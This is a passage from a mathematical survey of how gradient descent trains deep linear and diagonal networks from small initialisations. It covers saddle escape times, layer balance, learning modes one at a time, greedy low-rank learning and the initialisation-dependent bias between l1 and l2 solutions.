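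Deeper networks can separate the modes without extremely small starting values, but they do not do so in less time. A two-factor network that starts at 10^(−10) escapes after 23 units of time, while a three-factor network that starts at 0.01 takes 100.

### Random starts leave as a network of width one

The chains above start with equal weights, but the matrices of a real network do not. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) treated the general case. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, multiplied all the weights by α, and ran gradient flow on a convex cost, letting α shrink to zero with the width held fixed. As α shrinks, the weights at any fixed time tend to zero, because the network has not yet left the saddle. Jacot and colleagues therefore measured time from the escape and studied the path the weights follow around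 it.

Their theorem assumes that the largest singular value s_1 of G is unique. As α goes to zero, the path converges to that of a network with one unit in each hidden layer, embedded in the wider network by a rotation of each hidden layer. Only the rotations depend on the random draw. The convergence holds with probability 1 for two or three factors, and with probability at least 1/2 for four or more. The escape time is of order log(1/α) for two factors and α^(−(L−2)) for more, as in the chain.

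The leading term has degree L in the weights, so doubling all of them multiplies it by 2^L. Jacot and colleagues use this to show that, on the leading term, the path from αθ_0 has the same shape as the path from θ_0, but is α times as large and is followed α^(L−2) times as fast. For L = 3 and α = 0.01, the path is a hundred times smaller and takes a hundred times longer. This reproduces the power law without assuming that the weights are equal.

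The start determines little of the direction because, while the weights are small, their direction (the weight vector divided by its length) moves to lower the leading term on the unit sphere. A smaller α gives the direction more time to settle before the weights grow large enough for the rest of the loss to matter. The leading term is lowest on the sphere when every factor has rank one and the same norm, the first factor responds only to input along v_1, the last produces output only along u_1, and each factor after the first responds only to the direction that the previous factor outputs.

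A path along this best direction escapes at what Jacot and colleagues call the optimal speed, s* = L^(−(L−2)/2) s_1. Let n be the length of the vector of all weights. Along the optimal path, n grows like exp(s* t) for two factors, and for more factors it obeys dn/dt = s* n^(L−1). This is the equation for the equal-weight chain rewritten in terms of n, because L weights of size u form a vector of length √L u. The speed s* equals s_1 at depth 2, about 0.58 s_1 at depth 3 and 0.25 s_1 at depth 4. Jacot and colleagues prove that no path leaving the origin can grow faster than the optimal path near the saddle.

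Deep networks are harder to analyse. The usual tool for studying paths near a saddle, the Hartman–Grobman theorem, compares the flow with its linear approximation, which is zero at the origin when there are three or more factors. Jacot and colleagues therefore proved a replacement that compares the flow with the flow on the leading term. It matches the paths of the two flows one to one, but only for paths that escape faster than (L−1)/(L+1) times the optimal speed.

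The other difficulty is that the leading term has saddles away from the origin, where a path could end. With three factors, some factor is non-zero at any such saddle, and changing the other two together lowers the leading term at second order. The saddle is therefore strict, and a random start almost surely avoids it. With four factors, a point where only one factor is non-zero has no direction that lowers the leading term at second order, because the term changes only if the other three factors all change.

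The probability of 1/2 comes from a symmetry. Flipping the sign of W_1 flips the sign of the leading term, so half of all random starts have a negative value. The leading term is zero at all its saddles and gradient flow only lowers it, so a start with a negative value can't end at a saddle. Jacot and colleagues found no proof for the other half, but they conjecture that the probability is 1 at every depth.

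They add that the gap closes if the layers start balanced, meaning the conserved matrix W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} − W_l W_l^T is zero for every pair of neighbouring layers. The layers then stay balanced, and the only balanced saddle of the leading term is the origin. This reasoning fails when input and output are both single numbers, because a balanced start whose product has the wrong sign then goes straight to the origin. A chain of equal positive weights does this when the target is −1.

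*Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) proves the logarithmic and power-law escape times at every depth for networks with one output and hidden layers about as wide as the input. The result holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension grows. In high dimensions, a random starting map is nearly perpendicular to the target, so even an overlap with the wrong sign is very small, and gradient flow corrects it while the weights are still close to their starting size.

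Watanabe and colleagues then measure time from the escape, so their comparison of depths leaves out the escape delay. On tasks where much of the target lies along input directions of low variance, extra depth makes the loss fall with a steeper power of time. On easier tasks, depth does not change the power.

### The number of small layers sets the delay

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) considered networks whose first r layers start at a small scale ε while the rest start at a scale of about one. They proved that r, not the total depth L, determines how the escape time grows as ε shrinks. Their theorem covers smooth nonlinear activations, but it is easiest to see why r matters in a linear chain.

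Let the r small weights all equal w, and let κ be the product of the remaining weights, which hardly change during the escape. Then

dw/dt = κΓ w^(r−1),

where Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of output times input. For a network with a single output, this is the only non-zero singular value of G, so Γ plays the part of s_1. The equation is the one for a chain of depth r. The table gives the times for a six-layer chain with ε = 0.01 and κ = Γ = 1.

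| Small layers r | Escape time, up to a constant factor | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ | about 1 |
| 2 | log(1/ε)/Γ | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/(εΓ) | 100 |
| 4 | 1/(ε²Γ) | 5,000 |
| 6 | 1/(ε⁴Γ) | 25 million |

A linear network may start near a point where r of its factors are zero and the others are not. With r = 1 this point is not a saddle, because the zero factor still receives a gradient, so there is no plateau. With r = 2 the delay is only logarithmic, however many layers the network has.

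The chain calculation assumes that the small layers grow together. In a linear network, the same conservation law guarantees this, because it fixes the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers. A nonlinear activation σ between the layers breaks this law, because scaling up the layer before it no longer has the same effect as scaling up the layer after it by the same factor.

Rawal and DeWeese show that the error in the balance law depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to the activation. This quantity is zero for a linear activation. For tanh it is about −(2/3)z³, which has magnitude below 0.001 at z = 0.1. The law is therefore accurate while the signals are small, and their proof mainly shows that the errors stay negligible until the network has escaped the origin. A matrix version of the law also keeps the directions of neighbouring small layers aligned.

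The theorem assumes squared error, gradient flow, a single output and a smooth activation with σ(0) = 0 and positive slope at zero. Tanh and GELU meet the activation conditions, but ReLU does not. The inputs must have zero mean and well-behaved moments, and Γ must not be zero. The small layers must start within constant factors of ε, and the other layers must pass signals on without shrinking them.

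The starting network must also have a positive overlap, of order ε^r, with the linear part of the target. Rawal and DeWeese assume this rather than claim that random draws satisfy it with high probability. Flipping the sign of the first layer reverses the sign of the overlap in the linearised network, so a symmetric random start meets the condition at most half of the time. The condition excludes roughly the same starts for which Jacot and colleagues lacked a proof.

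To test the law, Rawal and DeWeese ran population gradient flow on finite-width networks with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted the unknown constant at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales, which matched closely. They also used images from two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, as inputs. A constant fitted to one MNIST condition predicted escape times for other targets, other starting scales and the CIFAR-10 images. The predictions still matched when they used gradient descent with finite steps and when they trained on small random batches. These tests cover only the first escape.

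### From escape to a global minimum

Leaving the origin does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. For models with more than two factors, proofs that training reaches one from a random start are recent. The two-factor case shows what such a proof needs.

Consider a network with one input, one output and many hidden units. Let p be the average squared incoming weight, q the average squared outgoing weight and r the end-to-end map, which we take as the average of incoming times outgoing weight. For squared error with target β, a suitable choice of time unit gives

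dr/dt = (p + q)(β − r).

Training can stall only if p and q both approach zero, but p − q and pq − r² stay constant during training. If the weights start independent with average square σ², then p = q = σ² and r = 0 at the start. It follows that p = q and p² = r² + σ⁴ throughout training, so p and q never drop below σ² and the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−4σ²t). With a single hidden unit, pq = r² always holds, so p and q can both approach zero if they start equal.

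In *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, Zhang and Peyré (2026) prove the general version for any input and output dimension and any smooth loss that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, under which the squared gradient is at least 2κ times the remaining loss. If the weights start with covariance σ²I, the remaining loss falls exponentially at a rate of at least 4σ²κ. Finite-width networks with random starting weights keep almost the same rate, provided the width is at least a constant multiple of the rank of the starting covariance. The guarantee also holds for gradient descent with small enough steps.

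The guaranteed rate shrinks with the square of the starting scale. For σ = 0.01 and κ = 1 it is 0.0004, so the bound guarantees only that the loss falls by a factor of e every 2,500 units of time. The strongest mode escapes far sooner, after about 4.6/s_1. The guaranteed rate is so slow because it must also cover directions in which the target is zero. No signal makes the weights grow in those directions, so only the starting weights reduce any error there.

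Depth removes this protection in a chain of single weights. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proves that the number of steps then grows exponentially with the depth k, even though the starting weights are not small. The result holds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as k grows. Under Xavier initialisation, each weight has mean zero and variance one. Such a Gaussian weight has an average absolute value below 0.8, so the product of 50 of them has an average absolute value below 0.8^50, or about 10^(−5). The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is exponentially small too.

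Weights that start near 1 have the same problem if the target is negative. They all shrink together until one crosses zero, which gives the product the right sign, and then the others grow again. The balance law explains why the crossing takes so long. Suppose there are seven weights, and the squares of six of them each exceed the square of the seventh by 0.01. When the seventh reaches zero, the other six equal 0.1. With a target of −1, the seventh then moves at a speed of only 0.1^6, or one millionth. Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound for chains whose weights start at sufficiently different sizes, so in those chains gradient descent does eventually get a weight across zero.

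Shamir's experiments with 25×25 matrices and the target −I indicate that the exponential slowdown can also occur in wider networks. But the theorem covers only chains, and Shamir warns that it does not prove gradient descent fails on deep linear networks in general. Wider layers, a different starting scale, added noise or adaptive step sizes might all avoid the problem.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* that, with four square factors, gradient descent from a small Gaussian start reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time. They describe this as the first such result for general deep linear networks from random starts outside the lazy regime. The proof requires a target with equal singular values and adds a penalty to the loss that keeps neighbouring layers balanced. The guarantee holds with high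 probability for complex weights, but with a probability of only about 1/2 for real weights.

The failures with real weights happen in training itself, rather than reflecting a weakness of the proof. Luo and colleagues show that gradient flow with exactly balanced layers, started from random real weights, misses the global minimum at least half of the time. The cause is again a sign, this time of the determinant. Under balanced flow, no singular value of the end-to-end map can reach zero in finite time, so the map's determinant can't change sign. If it starts with the opposite sign to the target's determinant, training can only approach a saddle where at least one mode is missing. Complex weights avoid this problem because a complex determinant can travel around zero without passing through it. The weights in Shamir's chains avoid it because they are not balanced, so one of them can cross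 zero while the others stay away from it.

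## How singular values are learned one after another

With a small initialisation, the weaker modes are still close to zero when the strongest mode has escaped from the origin. Training then fits them in order of strength, and the loss falls in steps, with a plateau before each step. Balanced layers simplify the calculation by reducing the equations for L matrices to one equation per singular value.

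### Why neighbouring layers stay balanced

Take two neighbouring factors, W_l and W_{l+1}. Let B be the product of all factors after W_{l+1} and F the product of all factors before W_l, so that A = B W_{l+1} W_l F. If there are no such factors, B or F is the identity. Gradient flow gives

dW_l/dt = −W_{l+1}^T B^T ∇C(A) F^T and dW_{l+1}/dt = −B^T ∇C(A) F^T W_l^T.

Multiply the equation for W_l by W_l^T on the right, and the equation for W_{l+1} by W_{l+1}^T on the left. The right-hand sides are now identical, so

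(dW_l/dt) W_l^T = W_{l+1}^T (dW_{l+1}/dt).

Adding to each side its own transpose gives the rate of change of W_l W_l^T on the left and of W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} on the right. The difference W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} − W_l W_l^T therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. The derivation doesn't depend on the form of the cost, so this also holds when we observe only part of the target.

For a product of two single weights, u and v, the conserved quantity is u² − v². Saxe and colleagues trace it to a symmetry of the loss, which stays the same when u is multiplied by a number and v is divided by that number, because the product doesn't change. Noether's theorem from physics links such symmetries to conserved quantities.

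Suppose the target is 1 and the weights start at u = 0.01 and v = 0.002. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² at its initial value of 0.000096, so when the product reaches 1, the weights are 1.000024 and 0.999976. They are almost equal, although they started a factor of five apart. In general, a start at scale α leaves a mismatch of order α² between layers, while the weights of a fitted mode grow to order one, so a small start is nearly balanced for most of training. Finite steps change u² − v² only slightly. In this example, each step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − uv)², which brings the weights a little closer to balance.

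Layers are exactly balanced if W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^T for every pair of neighbouring layers. Neighbouring factors then have the same non-zero singular values, and the output directions of one factor are the input directions of the next. Each singular value σ of the end-to-end map is therefore w^L, where w is a singular value that all L factors share.

### The equation for one singular value

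Let u and v be the output and input directions that go with σ at a given moment, and let g = −u^T ∇C(A) v. This number is the rate at which the cost falls as σ grows, and training A directly would give dσ/dt = g. In the factored model, the gradient for the value w in one factor is w^(L−1) g, because the other L − 1 factors multiply it. A change in that w then changes σ by w^(L−1) times as much. One factor thus contributes w^(2L−2) g to the speed of σ, and all L factors together give

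dσ/dt = L σ^(2−2/L) g.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proves this equation for balanced starts and a broad class of smooth costs. The factor σ^(2−2/L) makes large singular values grow faster than small ones, even if the cost would fall equally fast along both. The table compares σ = 0.1 with σ = 0.001 when g = 1.

| Depth | Speed at σ = 0.1 | Speed at σ = 0.001 | Ratio |
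|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.00030 | 464 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.00013 | 1,000 |

The directions u and v also change during training. Arora, Hu and colleagues proved that they can stay constant only when they align with the singular directions of the gradient. They tested this on two matrix completion tasks: a random 100×100 matrix of rank five with 2,000 known entries, and 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. In a two-factor model, the directions stayed closely aligned with the gradient while the singular values were changing. With two and three factors, each singular value grew slowly near zero and then rose quickly, and the rise was sharper with three. The fitted matrices had a few large singular values and many small ones.

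They also worked through the case where the target is known only from a single measurement, ⟨B, A⟩ = b. The gradient is then a multiple of B, so once the directions have aligned, g for each singular value is proportional to a singular value of B. Suppose B has singular values 1 and 0.5, and both singular values of A start at 10^(−6). When the larger singular value of A reaches 1, the smaller is 0.5 with one factor, 0.001 with two and about 0.000008 with three. Training stops once the measurement fits, so the smaller one grows no further.

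### One logistic curve per mode

If the data reveal the whole target, the weaker modes keep growing until they fit too. Consider a two-factor network with cost ½‖A − M‖², where M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and start both factors at α times the identity. The end-to-end map then keeps the same singular directions as M, and for a mode of strength s the number g is s − σ. The equation becomes

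dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

Its solution is the logistic curve, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit:

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ_0 − 1) e^(−2st)), with σ_0 = α².

The singular value grows exponentially while it is small and levels off at s. It stops being small near t = log(1/σ_0)/(2s), which equals log(1/α)/s. This is the escape time from the origin, now applied to each mode with its own s. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, write α for the starting size of the product and μ for the strength, so their formula for this time is log(1/α)/(2μ).

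If the modes have strengths 4, 2 and 1 and the weights start at 0.001, the product starts at 10^(−6) and half the squared error starts at 10.5.

| Strength | Switching time | Time at half strength | Time to rise from 10% to 90% | Half the squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0 |

The loss curve has plateaus. At t = 2.6 the loss is 2.44, and at t = 5 it is 0.48. Direct regression on A from zero would give a loss of 10.5 e^(−2t), which has no plateaus.

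Starting the product closer to zero lengthens the plateaus but doesn't change how long each rise takes. If the product starts at 10^(−12), the switching times double to 3.5, 6.9 and 13.8. If it starts at 0.01, the rises overlap. The mode of strength 2 passes 10% of its target at t = 0.77, before the mode of strength 4 reaches 90% of its own at t = 1.02.

### From special starts to finite ones

Saxe and colleagues solved the two-factor equations in 2013 for whitened inputs and a special start. Recall the vectors a_i, the hidden layer's response to the input direction of mode i, and b_i, the weights from the hidden units to its output direction. Away from the origin, they obey

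da_i/dt = (s_i − a_i · b_i) b_i − Σ_{j≠i} (a_i · b_j) b_j,

with a matching equation for b_i. The first term makes a_i and b_i align and grow until their product is s_i. The sum pushes a_i away from the vectors of the other modes, until different modes use perpendicular hidden directions. If the modes start perpendicular, the sum is zero for good, and each mode follows its own logistic curve. This is the case that Saxe and colleagues solved. For random small starts they relied on simulations, in which the logistic curves were a good approximation, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat.

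They extended the solution to any depth, where a mode of strength s obeys the singular-value equation with g = s − σ. They also found that depth adds only a limited number of training steps, of order s/ε even for infinite depth, if the end-to-end map starts at the same size ε in every network and each depth has its best step size. On MNIST, they trained linear networks of up to 100 layers from special starts with ε = 0.001, and the training time levelled off as depth increased.

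Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, dropped the assumption of whitened inputs and described exactly what happens in the limit as the initial weights shrink to zero. If the weights start at e^(−δ), every switching time grows in proportion to δ, so they measured time in units of δ. As δ grows, the curve for each mode approaches a step that jumps from zero to its final value at time 1/c_i, where c_i is the i-th singular value of the input–output correlation matrix. Between two jumps, the end-to-end map is a reduced-rank regression solution, meaning the best fit of its rank.

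With unwhitened inputs, the order of learning depends on how strongly each input correlates with the output, not on the size of its final coefficient. Suppose one input has variance 1 and coefficient 1, and another has variance 0.1 and coefficient 5. Their correlations with the output are 1 and 0.5, so the network learns the input with the smaller coefficient first.

Gidel and colleagues also proved the result for gradient descent with finite steps. The step size must be small compared with the gaps between modes, but it does not have to shrink as the run gets longer. The run length grows without bound as the initialisation shrinks to zero, so the usual argument that gradient descent stays close to gradient flow, which works only over a fixed time, does not apply.

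Their result assumes that the initial singular directions match those of the correlation matrix and that the input covariance is diagonal, or nearly so, in the same basis. They measured how far real data depart from this second condition, on a scale where 0 means that it holds exactly. The departure was 0.028 for MNIST, 0.030 for CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for the larger image collection ImageNet. The departure from whitening was much larger, about 0.7 on all three. The assumption is therefore more plausible than whitening, but real data still fall outside the theorem, which allows a departure of only e^(−δ² log δ), or about 10^(−17) for weights that start at 0.007.

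Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied how small a finite initialisation must be for modes to be learned one after another. Suppose this means that the stronger mode reaches 90% of its strength before the weaker passes 10% of its own (their theorem allows other thresholds). If the stronger mode is only 10% stronger, a two-factor model needs a product that starts below about 10^(−10) of the weaker mode's strength, so for a mode of strength 1 the weights must start below 10^(−5). With three factors, a product of about 10^(−7) is small enough, so the weights can start at 0.0046. In general, as the modes get closer in strength, the required starting product shrinks exponentially for two factors but only as a power of the gap for three or more.

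They proved this for a model in which each coefficient is a power of a single weight, and showed that the same equations hold for a fully observed matrix if every factor starts as a multiple of the identity. For two factors, they also proved a version for gradient descent with finite steps.

In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) analysed gradient descent from an identity initialisation at every depth. They gave explicit time intervals during which the end-to-end map is close to the best fit of a given rank. They tracked progress by the effective rank, defined here as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. For a 200×200 target with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, the best fits of rank one, two and three have effective ranks of 1, 1.5 and 1.6. In a two-factor simulation, the effective rank fell to 1, then rose to 1.5 and later to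 1.6, with plateaus in the predicted intervals.

Balanced layers that start at the identity can't produce a negative eigenvalue. Chou and colleagues proved that training then fits the positive eigenvalues and leaves zeros in place of the negative ones. If one factor starts slightly smaller than the rest, it can cross zero while the others stay positive, and training recovers the whole target.

### Random starts with a fully observed target

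Recent work has removed the need for a special start. For the symmetric model A = UU^T, in a suitable unit of time, gradient flow on a fully observed target obeys dU/dt = (M − UU^T)U. If U starts at U_0, the solution is

A(t) = Y K^(−1) Y^T, where Y = e^(Mt) U_0 and K = I + 2∫_0^t Y^T Y dτ.

The matrix Y gives the size the weights would reach if their growth never slowed. The matrix K accumulates that growth and holds each fitted mode at its target strength. If the weights start at scale α, the part of Y along mode i has size about α e^(s_i t). When t is between log(1/α)/s_k and log(1/α)/s_(k+1), this size is much larger than one for the k strongest modes and much smaller than one for the rest. If U_0 has enough columns in general position, A(t) is then close to the best rank-k fit.

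*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) makes this argument precise with explicit bounds on α. The bounds require a smaller α when neighbouring modes have similar strengths, but some α always satisfies them if the strengths differ.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a similar theorem for networks with two separate factors. At time τ log(1/ρ), where ρ is the scale of the initialisation, the network has learned exactly the modes with strength above 1/(2τ), if it has enough hidden units. For strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the thresholds are τ = 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The logistic formula gives the same thresholds if ρ is the starting size of the product. The singular directions settle earlier, while the loss has hardly changed, hence the word "silent" in the title. After that, the network spends a time of order log(1/ρ) near each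 saddle and a time of order one moving to the next.

These theorems assume that every entry of the target is observed. Each mode then has a fixed strength, and fitting one mode does not change the others. When only some entries are observed, the gradient at a new saddle depends on what training has already fitted, so the modes of the initial gradient no longer determine the later steps.

### Greedy low-rank learning

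Li and colleagues proposed a simple algorithm, greedy low-rank learning, as a description of gradient flow on partly observed targets. It applies to a convex cost C over symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, written as A = UU^T. It works as follows:

1. Begin with A = 0, which corresponds to a U with no columns.
2. Compute −∇C(A) and find its largest eigenvalue λ and the matching unit eigenvector u. If λ is zero or negative, A already minimises the cost, so stop.
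3. Add a new column √ε u to U, with ε very small.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns until the gradient vanishes, then return to step 2.

The new column adds ε uu^T to A, which changes the cost by −ελ plus terms of order ε². No other unit vector gives a larger initial drop, so the algorithm leaves each saddle in the steepest direction.

For the fully observed target with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, the algorithm fits the modes in three rounds, in the same order as the logistic curves. For the partly observed 2×2 matrix with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?), −∇C(0) is proportional to the matrix of known entries, with a zero for the unknown one. Its eigenvalues are in the ratio 2.56 to −1.56, and its top eigenvector is about (0.79, 0.62). Starting from a small multiple of this vector, gradient descent converges to the column (1, 2), which fits all known entries and sets the missing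 one to 4. The gradient is then zero, so the algorithm stops after one round.

Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit, an older method, picks new directions in the same way but then adjusts only their coefficients. Greedy low-rank learning lets all the columns keep rotating and growing during training. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the greedy method predicted better when the true matrix had low rank, but it took more computation.

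Li and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary gradient descent on a random 20×20 matrix of rank three, with 30% of the entries known. Across 20 random starts at each scale, the path of two-factor gradient descent moved closer to the algorithm's path as the scale shrank. Gradient descent with three or more factors passed much closer to the same saddles, and two factors needed far smaller starts to get as close. This fits the earlier calculation that, with three or more factors, the weaker modes grow only by a constant factor while the strongest one escapes. Li and colleagues proved such a bound for the first round from an identity start and expect it to hold in later rounds.

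### What is proved about the later saddles

For two factors, Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the first round of the algorithm. They assumed that the largest eigenvalue of −∇C(0) is positive and unique, and that the starting point has some overlap with its eigenvector, as a random one does. As α shrinks, the path, with time measured from the escape from the origin, converges to the same limiting path from any such start. If the first round ends at a global minimum, gradient flow ends there too.

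The error bound can shrink slowly as the starting product gets smaller. If the second eigenvalue is half of the first, the bound scales as the fifth root of the product's starting size, so starting with a product a million times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of only 16.

The proof for the first saddle can be this general because a random draw almost surely gives the weights some component along the direction of fastest escape. The weights are not redrawn at the next saddle, so gradient flow arrives with the small deviations left by earlier training, and these might contain too little of that saddle's direction of fastest escape. Jacot and colleagues call such arrivals bad directions. To prove that gradient flow follows a later round, Li and colleagues had to assume that it does not arrive along a bad direction. They expect this to hold in typical cases and leave the proof to future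 work.

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the pattern holds at any depth. In the limit of small α, gradient flow would pass from the origin to a saddle that a network of width one can represent, then to one that a network of width two can represent, and so on until it reaches a global minimum. Each saddle would be a local minimum for a network of the corresponding width. The random draw would affect the path only by rotating the hidden layers. The limiting paths would be exactly balanced because they connect back to the origin, even though a random start at any positive α is almost surely unbalanced.

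They illustrated the conjecture with a network of depth four and width 100, trained to complete a 10×10 matrix of rank three from initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. The loss plateaued three times, first at the origin and then at two later saddles. They also ran a greedy algorithm that trains a network of width one, then widens it by one unit at a time. When they projected the weights onto a plane, the path of gradient descent closely followed that of the greedy algorithm. The pattern appeared at a practical starting scale in this run, but a single small example gives little evidence of how often it fails.

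A small example shows how greedy low-rank learning can fail to predict where gradient flow ends. Suppose the data reveal only the diagonal of a 2×2 matrix, with entries 2 and 1, and the model is UU^T, where U is a 2×2 matrix with rows x and y. The diagonal entries of UU^T are ‖x‖² and ‖y‖², and the off-diagonal entry is x · y. Because the loss depends only on the lengths of the rows, gradient flow stretches the rows without turning them. From a small start, x grows first, and the product approaches the saddle with diagonal entries 2 and 0. Then y grows until its length is 1. The final off-diagonal entry is √2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two rows at the start. This entry depends on the random draw, however small the initialisation scale α is, whereas greedy low-rank learning always makes it zero.

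In this example, gradient flow arrives at the saddle along a bad direction. Near the saddle, the lower diagonal entry is ‖y‖² and the off-diagonal entry is of order ‖y‖, which is much larger when y is small. The deviation from the saddle therefore lies almost entirely off the diagonal, where it has no effect on the loss. The saddle is not a local minimum among rank-one matrices, because a rank-one matrix could fit both diagonal entries. The conjecture covers any convex cost, so it needs an extra condition to exclude such targets.

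Depth adds another difficulty, because with three or more factors the later saddles have a different local shape from the origin. At a saddle where the network has fitted one mode, the loss curves upwards in the directions that would disturb that mode. Gradient descent must escape through the remaining flat directions, where the loss looks much as it does near the origin, but the two sets of directions interact. Jacot and colleagues name this as the second obstacle to a proof. The bad directions would be easier to handle if a little random noise moved the weights near each saddle.

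### What has been added since

For models with two factors, we now understand at least part of how gradient descent moves past the later saddles. According to *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026), work from 2023 followed gradient descent through every phase, up to the rank of the target. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) notes that such proofs for two-layer networks rest on assumptions about the data. For example, the proof by Jikai Jin and co-authors concerns matrix sensing and assumes that the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, which keeps the gradient close to that of the fully observed problem. Matrix completion does not meet this condition, because every measurement is zero for a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved.

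*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes training in two-layer networks as alternating between dormant and active hidden units. Dormant units turn towards a useful direction while their weights are still tiny, and active units fit the data. In fully connected linear networks, this procedure becomes identical to greedy low-rank learning as the initialisation shrinks to zero. The paper only conjectures that gradient flow follows this procedure.

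Other new proofs change the model or restrict the target. *Direction-Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (2026) trains separate matrices for the directions and magnitudes of the modes, and proves that the model learns the modes in sequence if each is at least ten times as strong as the next. Luo and colleagues' convergence proof for four factors covers random starts, but only for targets whose singular values are all equal, so there is no order of learning to explain. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) obtains the full loss curve of large symmetric factorisations from random starts, again for a target with equal modes.

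For products of tensors (arrays with more than two indices), the random draw of starting weights can matter even as their scale shrinks to zero. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* finds that a diagonal tensor model also learns in greedy steps in this limit, but tiny differences between the starting weights determine which steps it takes.

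## Diagonal networks: how the scale moves the solution between two norms

When many maps fit the data exactly, the starting scale α influences which of them training finds. In a diagonal network each coefficient has its own weights, so we can work out this influence exactly. Woodworth and colleagues did so for the model β_i = w_(+,i)² − w_(−,i)², where every weight starts at α. A large α leads to the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, a tiny α leads to the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, and a moderate α leads to a fit between the two.

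### The function that training minimises

Put one training example in each row of a matrix X, so that an exact fit means Xβ = y, and let g be the gradient of the cost with respect to β. The chain rule gives

dw_(+,i)/dt = −2 g_i w_(+,i) and dw_(−,i)/dt = 2 g_i w_(−,i).

Each weight changes in proportion to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials. Let z_i be −4 times the integral of g_i from the start of training to the present. Then w_(+,i) = α e^(z_i/2) and w_(−,i) = α e^(−z_i/2), and so

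β_i = α²(e^(z_i) − e^(−z_i)) = 2α² sinh(z_i).

For squared error, g is X^T times the vector of prediction errors, up to a constant. Its integral is therefore X^T times some vector too, and we can write z = X^T ν, where ν has one entry per training example. At every moment of training, then,

β = 2α² sinh(X^T ν).

Now suppose that training reaches an exact fit. We look for a function Q_α such that this fit is the one with the smallest Q_α. At such a minimum, Q_α cannot have a slope along any direction that preserves the fit, which means that its gradient must be a weighted sum of the rows of X, or ∇Q_α(β) = X^T ν. Solving the formula for β gives X^T ν = arcsinh(β/2α²). The two conditions agree if the slope of Q_α in coefficient i is arcsinh(β_i/2α²). Integrating gives

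Q_α(β) = α² Σ_i q(β_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

Q_α is strictly convex, so only one exact fit satisfies the condition, and gradient flow ends there.

The two norms come from the two ends of q. Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4. If α is large, every ratio β_i/α² is small and Q_α is about ‖β‖²/(4α²), a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm. For large |z|, q(z) is about |z|(ln|z| − 1). If α is small, then

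Q_α(β) ≈ Σ_i |β_i| (ln(1/α²) + ln|β_i| − 1).

As α shrinks, ln(1/α²) outgrows the other terms in the bracket. Dividing Q_α by ln(1/α²) doesn't move its minimum, and the result approaches the ℓ1 norm.

In the earlier example β_1 + 2β_2 = 2, the fit of least ℓ2 norm is (0.4, 0.8) and the fit of least ℓ1 norm is (0, 1). Here X is the single row (1, 2) and ν is a single number, so β_1 = 2α² sinh(ν) and β_2 = 2α² sinh(2ν). Their ratio β_2/β_1 is 2 cosh(ν), which equals 2 at ν = 0 and grows with ν. The equation determines ν for each α.

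| α | ν | β_1 | β_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

In plain regression, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to the starting point. Woodworth and colleagues show that the analogous rule for diagonal networks, which picks the exact fit whose weights are nearest to the starting weights, gives the right limits for very large and very small α but the wrong answer in between. In the example with α = 0.01, the nearest weights that fit the equation give β_1 ≈ 0.0003, whereas gradient flow gives 0.010. As α shrinks, the distance in weight space approaches the ℓ1 norm at a polynomial rate, while Q_α approaches it only logarithmically.

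### How small α has to be

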